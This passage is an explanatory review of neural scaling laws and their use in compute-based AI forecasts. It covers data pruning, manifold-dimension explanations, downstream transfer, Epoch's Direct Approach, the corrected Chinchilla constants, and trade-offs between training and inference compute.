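Splitting compute wrongly between model size and training data wastes some of it, though perhaps less than the dispute suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes Hoffmann's law is correct and estimates how much developers would gain by switching to it from Kaplan's. The gain is less than tenfold over much of the range of compute in current use. Compute-optimal training also ignores the compute needed to run the finished model, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer than either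 Kaplan or Hoffmann recommends.

### Does loss have to follow a power law?

All of these exponents apply to training examples drawn more or less at random. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked in *Beyond neural scaling laws* what happens if researchers choose the examples instead.

A toy case shows why this could help. Suppose a learner has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point lies above or below it. With random points, the learner needs about a million examples to locate the cut-off to within a millionth. If each new point falls in the middle of the remaining range, it needs only 20. Most random examples are redundant because they lie where the learner already knows the answer.

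Sorscher's team worked this out mathematically for a very simple network, the student, which learns to copy the labels given by another, the teacher. With random examples the error falls as 1/D. They then ranked the examples by how close they lay to the teacher's dividing line, and kept only the closest ones, which are the hardest. The error could now fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, but only under certain conditions:

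- The original collection has to be large. With little data, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random, and it is better to keep the easy ones.
- The ranking has to be good. The cleanest result assumes that it is perfect.
- The fraction kept has to shrink as the collection grows. With a fixed fraction, the error falls exponentially at first and then goes back to 1/D.

Villalobos reports that, on some tasks at least, loss can scale exponentially "with dataset size", but he omits the important qualification that this size counts only the examples kept after pruning. Someone still has to collect and rank the discarded examples. In the toy case, selecting the 20 useful points from existing data requires a collection of about a million, so the error still falls only as a power of the data collected.

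In experiments on three image datasets, Sorscher and colleagues saw error fall faster than a power law, and they describe the results as "signatures" of exponential scaling. They also compared ten ways of ranking examples on ImageNet. Most worked poorly, and the best needed a lot of computation and a label for every image. Their own method, which needs less computation and no labels, performed nearly as well as the best.

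A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that score-based pruning generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, because the remaining data no longer resembles the original distribution. Most of the methods then do worse than random selection, in the same range where the exponential gains were supposed to appear. The case for exponential scaling is therefore solid in the idealised theory but much weaker in practice. None of this contradicts the power law that Hestness's team measured for randomly sampled data.

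Most of the apparent disagreement about how fast models improve comes from what the formulas include and what is counted. For loss against compute, Kaplan's team reported an exponent of 0.057, while fits to Hoffmann's data give 0.155 to 0.178. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible loss, whereas Hoffmann's exponent applies only to the loss above the irreducible part. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to curves simulated from Hoffmann's, using small models and leaving out embeddings as Kaplan's team had, they got 0.066 to 0.069.

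### Why would the exponent depend on the data?

The explanation that Villalobos found most convincing ties the exponent to the data's intrinsic dimension, d. This is the dimension of the data manifold, the surface on which the data effectively lies, and it can be far smaller than the number of pixels in a photograph. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue as follows:

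1. Divide a d-dimensional space into small cubes with sides of length s. This takes about s⁻ᵈ cubes. If the model has a fixed number of parameters for each cube, N is proportional to s⁻ᵈ.
2. Within each cube, the model approximates the true function by a linear piece, as many common networks do. If the function is smooth, the error of the approximation is proportional to s².
3. Squared error and cross-entropy both grow with the square of a small error, so the reducible loss is proportional to s⁴.
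4. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

The scaling exponent is therefore 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 8 dimensions the exponent is 0.5, and halving the reducible loss takes four times as many parameters. With 40 dimensions the exponent is 0.1, and halving the reducible loss takes 1,024 times as many. The argument may also explain why different architectures have similar exponents, because they are learning the same data.

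To test this, Sharma and Kaplan measured d separately. They treated a trained network's internal state for each input as a point, and compared each point's distance to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only 1.014 times as far in 50. In artificial tasks, where they could set the number of input features between 2 and 19, the measured dimension matched 4 divided by the exponent almost exactly.

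The match was much poorer for language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-type model. They don't count this as a failure, because 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent. A function can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests if it has a simple structure, for example if it splits into parts that the network can learn separately. But a lower bound is not much use for forecasting. At 90 dimensions, 4/d implies that halving the reducible loss takes about six million times as many parameters, while an exponent of 0.076 implies about 9,000 times as many.

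The mismatch looks worse with Hoffmann's numbers. The theory concerns the reducible loss, and his team's model-size exponent for that loss was 0.34, which implies only about 12 dimensions. The comparison is rough because the models and text were different, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 12 and 90. The theory also can't supply the exponent before anyone has trained a model, because measuring d requires a trained network.

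Bahri and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), extended this explanation to the amount of data. They found that the exponent depends on d when a model is still resolving finer detail on the manifold. When the model is close to the limit set by its size or data, the exponent is typically 1.

Hutter's explanation rests on how often things occur and involves no geometry. His learner was limited only by the amount of data. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) extends his approach by also limiting model size, in a simplified model that predicts each word from the one before. Word frequencies seem a more natural starting point for language than geometry, because a few words are very common and most are rare, but this account too covers only very simple models so far.

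*Neural Scaling Universality* poses a different problem for the manifold theory. It predicts that reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6) when compute C is split optimally between model size and data, and finds good agreement on both Hoffmann's data and Farseer. If the exponent is the same for different datasets, it can't depend much on their dimension. Two collections of language-model runs are too few to establish that the exponent is the same. Still, Villalobos's claim that the inverse relationship between exponent and dimension holds "both empirically and theoretically" is too strong for language, where the only direct test gave an inequality.

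### Does a lower loss mean better results on other tasks?

A model that improves on its training task usually improves on similar tasks too. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss was higher than on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, and both losses fell together as the models grew. Villalobos accepts this result for similar tasks, but for very different ones he relies on *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-Training* (2021), in which Samira Abnar and colleagues report more than 4,800 experiments with image models of 10 million to 10 billion parameters. As accuracy on the upstream task rose, accuracy on the downstream tasks tended to level off, at a point that depended on the task. In some cases, improving one made the other worse.

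Villalobos cites "Tay et al. (2022)" twice, and the name covers two papers with different findings. The one relevant to his claim that architecture matters in transfer is *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, by Yi Tay, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues. They scaled up ten kinds of network and found that the best at one size was not always the best at another, so a developer who picks an architecture from small experiments may pick the wrong one for a larger model.

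*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, by Tay, Jason Wei and colleagues, reports the large gain from a little extra training. They briefly continued training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on a mixture of objectives that included filling in missing stretches of text. The resulting model matched the original's performance with about half the compute. This is evidence that a curve for downstream performance is specific to a training recipe. It is weaker evidence about whether upstream loss predicts downstream performance when the recipe stays the same.

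Researchers still disagree about whether performance on downstream tasks scales predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined published results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. In December 2025, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues responded to such pessimism in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Forecasters often predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, so errors in the first step carry over into the second. Krajewski's team instead fitted accuracy directly to the training budget.

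One study found that, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular benchmarks. If a model scores 50%, halving that quantity raises the score to 71%, and halving it again raises it to 84%. In tests on models with up to 17 billion parameters, the direct fit extrapolated better than the two-step method.

Both results can be true, because Lourie's team looked at how often regular trends appear across many tasks and set-ups, while Krajewski's team held the recipe nearly constant and used established benchmarks. A developer who changes only the scale is in the situation Krajewski's team studied, but someone forecasting the whole field is closer to the one Lourie's team studied, because developers keep changing their data, architectures and training methods. Small models may also give no signal to extrapolate from. Porian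 and colleagues point out that most abilities a model shows without further training do not appear at the sizes they studied.

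## What part do such formulas play in forecasts based on compute?

A forecast based on compute predicts what a model can do from the number of operations used to train it. Some authors need only the direction of a scaling law, which is that more compute lowers loss. Others calculate with its constants, and errors in those constants can greatly change the result.

Authors who cite Villalobos's review mostly need to know only that performance improves with compute, not by how much. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite it for the claim that more compute will probably keep improving models for the foreseeable future. They study how cheaper training spreads AI capabilities to more developers, and their graphs of performance against investment are purely conceptual, so they need no exponent. The citation is fair because they use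 "performance" to mean measures such as test loss, which the review covers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites "Villalobos, 2023", almost certainly the review, alongside Kaplan's paper for much the same point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the review among its references, and a university course on scaling includes it as a survey.

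Epoch's own forecast from a scaling law, the Direct Approach, doesn't cite the review. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) take their formula from Hoffmann's paper, though they thank Villalobos for comments.

### The Direct Approach, step by step

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to turn loss, which has no obvious everyday meaning, into something a forecaster can interpret. They ask how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a human's. The calculation has five steps:

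1. For a given compute budget, find the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss under the joint formula. Subtract E to get the reducible loss.
2. Treat the reducible loss as evidence. A model's cross-entropy on human text is the entropy of the text (the loss of a perfect predictor) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If E equals the entropy, the reducible loss equals the divergence. That is also the average evidence per token, in natural-log units, available to an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities.
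3. Convert evidence into tokens. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, which means odds of nine to one, or 2.20 in natural logarithms. The judge stops at the right answer nine times in ten and at the wrong one otherwise, so the average net evidence is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. The number of tokens needed is 1.76 divided by the reducible loss.
4. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because human judges miss much of the evidence. A person with a factor of 50 needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge.
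5. Choose a length of text over which the model should pass as human, and work backwards to the compute required.

The forecast for automating science uses the length of a scientific paper as a guide, which Epoch AI puts at about 5,600 tokens on average. With a slowdown factor of 53, the ideal judge must need about 106 tokens (5,600 / 53), so the reducible loss must fall to about 0.017 (1.76 / 106).

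The main assumption is that a model whose work nobody can distinguish from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use. Imitation may therefore be harder than competence, so Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as a soft upper bound on the compute required. They also assume that a formula fitted to web text applies to scientific writing, that it holds over many more orders of magnitude, and that the statistical properties of language stay the same throughout a text. The last assumption is a standard simplification, but a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back.

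Critics objected that E is only the loss that one family of models would approach on one dataset, and needn't equal the entropy of human text. Barnett replied that the two should coincide if the models are flexible enough, but granted that real models have limits, such as how much text they can consider at once, that would keep their loss above the entropy. This concession matters because if E is higher than the entropy by even 0.017, it uses up the whole allowance in the example, and no amount of compute is enough.

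Another objection was that science requires experiments as well as text. Barnett agreed that the method is about reasoning reliably over long passages, and that its link to scientific or economic change needs a separate argument.

### From required compute to a date

In a follow-up, Epoch AI combined the Direct Approach with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would, if widely deployed, bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The model uses effective compute, a measure in which better algorithms count as extra operations. In a simulation, transformative AI arrives when the effective compute available exceeds the amount required.

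Before calculating dates, Epoch AI reduced the probability of low compute requirements, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also shrank each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ to five-sevenths of its original size on a logarithmic scale, so that 10³² became 10³⁰, to turn the upper bound into something closer to a central estimate. The default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI cautioned that these figures came from an extrapolation and did not represent its authors' overall views.

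The scaling law contributes much less of the uncertainty than the two judgements about readers and texts, both of which came from polls inside Epoch. The poll's middle 70% range for the slowdown factor was about 10 to 290. Because reducible loss falls so slowly with compute, moving across that range changes the required compute by about eight orders of magnitude under the refitted constants below. Moving across the 80% range for text length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, changes it by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

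Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor, in which volunteers would see a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure of its origin. Until someone runs such an experiment, the date depends heavily on guesses. In May 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis tried other values it considered plausible, and some made the median date a few decades later.

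### Epoch's correction of Hoffmann's constants

Barnett and Besiroglu also worked with two others on Epoch's 2024 attempt to replicate Hoffmann's fit. They didn't have the original data, so they took a graph from Hoffmann's paper as a vector file, read each run's model size and compute from the position of its point, and worked out the loss from the point's colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of more than 400 runs and left out five that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

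They found that the published formula fitted the recovered data badly, that its confidence intervals were far too narrow, and that its constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. But Hoffmann's other two methods gave an optimum of about 20, and Chinchilla was trained at about that ratio.

There were two causes. First, the paper's text rounds the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best constants. The program also stopped early when the team refitted resampled data to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked extremely precise.

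The upper part of this table gives the constants, and the lower part gives values calculated from them. The losses are for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The last row uses the example of a 5,600-token paper and a slowdown factor of 53.

| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
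| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| a (model size) | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| b (data) | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Reducible part of that loss | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 7.1 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Orders of magnitude of compute to cut reducible loss tenfold | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| FLOP to pass as human for a whole paper | 2 × 10³¹ | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

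The predicted losses in the first and last columns differ by only 2%, but the Direct Approach uses only the reducible part, which is 36% smaller with the refit. The refit also makes reducible loss fall faster with compute. When N and D are split optimally, reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), and the exponent is about −0.154 with the published constants and −0.178 with the refit. Together, these two changes cut the compute required for the scientific paper by a factor of about 120.

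Rounding explains most of the published formula's poor fit to the data but little of this change. Restoring the missing digits lowers the requirement by less than half, and correcting the fit accounts for the rest of the reduction. A forecaster who checked only how well the unrounded formula fit the data might have thought the problem was solved.

Convergence Analysis reran Epoch's forecasting notebook with the refitted constants and, as the table would suggest, transformative AI arrived sooner. The notebook's other settings didn't match those of the published forecast, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the dates. Epoch AI's forecast had already allowed for considerable error in the exponents, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each, and the refitted b is 1.7 standard deviations above its central value. The forecast's log of changes ends in March 2024, a month before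 the refit appeared. (The page also prints A as 306 where Hoffmann's paper has 406.4, but this would lower Chinchilla's reducible loss only from 0.247 to 0.226.)

### How far the corrected constants can be trusted

The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, so Hoffmann's advice on how to split compute still holds, as Schaeffer and colleagues also found. Forecasting the compute needed for a tiny reducible loss is a much harder test of the same formula. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03, nearly twice the reducible loss of 0.017 allowed in the scientific paper example. That example also requires almost 300,000 times Chinchilla's training compute.

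Even a formula that fits the data well may leave forecasts of compute very uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including the one that Epoch reconstructed. They fitted the joint formula with a method close to Hoffmann's, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At up to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

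Part of this disagreement comes from imperfect fitting. The standard method's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum on the four sets, so some of the alternatives were better fits. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of about 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's remedy is to divide the possible constants into boxes and calculate the lowest error that any point in each box could have. If that error is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the box cannot contain the optimum, so the program discards it. It then subdivides the remaining boxes. This gives a range of predictions that covers every near-best fit within the limits of the search. A forecaster could use the whole range instead of one curve, but would still be assuming that the joint formula is right.

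### Compute spent after training

The Direct Approach estimates a training budget, but developers can also improve results by using more compute to run the finished model (inference). Villalobos and David Atkinson studied this trade-off in a separate Epoch report, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023). Governance researchers also cite that report, for example in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

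One way to make the trade is to train a smaller model on more data. Under Epoch's refit, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters matches its loss if it trains on 2.6 times as many tokens. Training then takes 30% more compute, but each later use takes about half as much. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs 21 times the tokens and about five times the training compute. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters can't match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of data, because the model-size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's reducible loss.

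The published constants misleadingly imply that the half-size model would match Chinchilla with 16% less training compute. Besiroglu and colleagues list Villalobos and Atkinson's report and the Direct Approach among the Epoch work that relied on those constants.

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at methods that don't depend on this formula, such as removing unneeded parameters or generating many answers and picking the best. As a rule of thumb, they say each method can reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude while increasing the other by somewhat more than one. When answers take little compute to check, as with formal proofs, repeated attempts could reduce training compute by three orders of magnitude while increasing inference compute by six.

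Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes from these estimates that developers should use similar amounts of compute on training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training compute allows a tenth of the inference compute for the same performance, the developer can use 10 units on each and reduce the total from 101 to 20. The conclusion holds as long as increasing one by some factor reduces the other by about the same factor, and developers haven't reached the limits of this tradeoff.

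In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the rule of thumb on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On a test of difficult science questions, models with about 10²⁴ FLOP of training needed 1.6 million inference tokens to reach a score that models with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though he reports 1.4. Either figure fits the rule. But smaller models usually use less compute per token, so the ratio in compute may be lower. He also found that scores level off as inference grows, and that models with more training compute did better at any given amount of inference.

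### A scaling law that includes inference

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, build repeated attempts into the joint formula. Their Train-to-Test law is

L = AN⁻ᵃ + BD⁻ᵇ + Gk⁻ᵍ + E

where k is the number of answers the model generates for each question, and G and g are fitted constants. L is now the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one answer is right. Training costs 6ND as before, and inference costs 2Nk for each token position. With a fixed inference budget, a larger model gets fewer attempts. For the price of one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model, a developer can have 70 attempts by a model with one billion.

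The benefit of extra attempts depends on how difficulty varies between questions. If a model has a 5% chance on every question, 70 independent attempts give it a 97% chance of getting each one right at least once. If it has a 10% chance on half the questions and none on the other half, its average is still 5%, but 70 attempts succeed on only about half the questions. Roberts and colleagues therefore fitted a second statistical model that predicts accuracy directly and allows for this variation.

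They fitted both to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. Following either meant training much smaller models, on far more tokens per parameter, than under Hoffmann's rule of 20. They then trained some models this way, and these outperformed models trained by Hoffmann's rule with the same inference budget. The advantage persisted after further training on example answers.

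This is good evidence that the best training plan depends on how people will use the model, but the size of the effect at the frontier is less certain. The projections go up to 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 10,000 times the compute of any model in the fit. The measure also counts a question as solved if any answer is right, so it suits proofs and programs that can be checked automatically better than tasks like legal advice, where someone has to find the right answer among the 70.

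Training-compute formulas also leave out improvements made after training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some of these techniques bring gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, for less than 1% of the training cost. Even a correct prediction of loss doesn't guarantee a useful product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

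### What Epoch forecasts now

Epoch AI's recent published work deals mostly with the supply and use of compute. The nine analyses from April to November 2026 on its page about scaling cover topics such as chip shipments, data centres, developers' spending and inference speed. None is presented as a forecast from a loss formula. One estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. Epoch AI likewise projects how many notable models will exceed given training-compute thresholds from inputs such as investment and the distribution of compute among models.

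Projections of chips or training runs don't need an exponent for loss, so the errors in Hoffmann's constants don't affect them. Scaling laws help explain why compute is worth forecasting, but these projections don't predict what the resulting models will be able to do.
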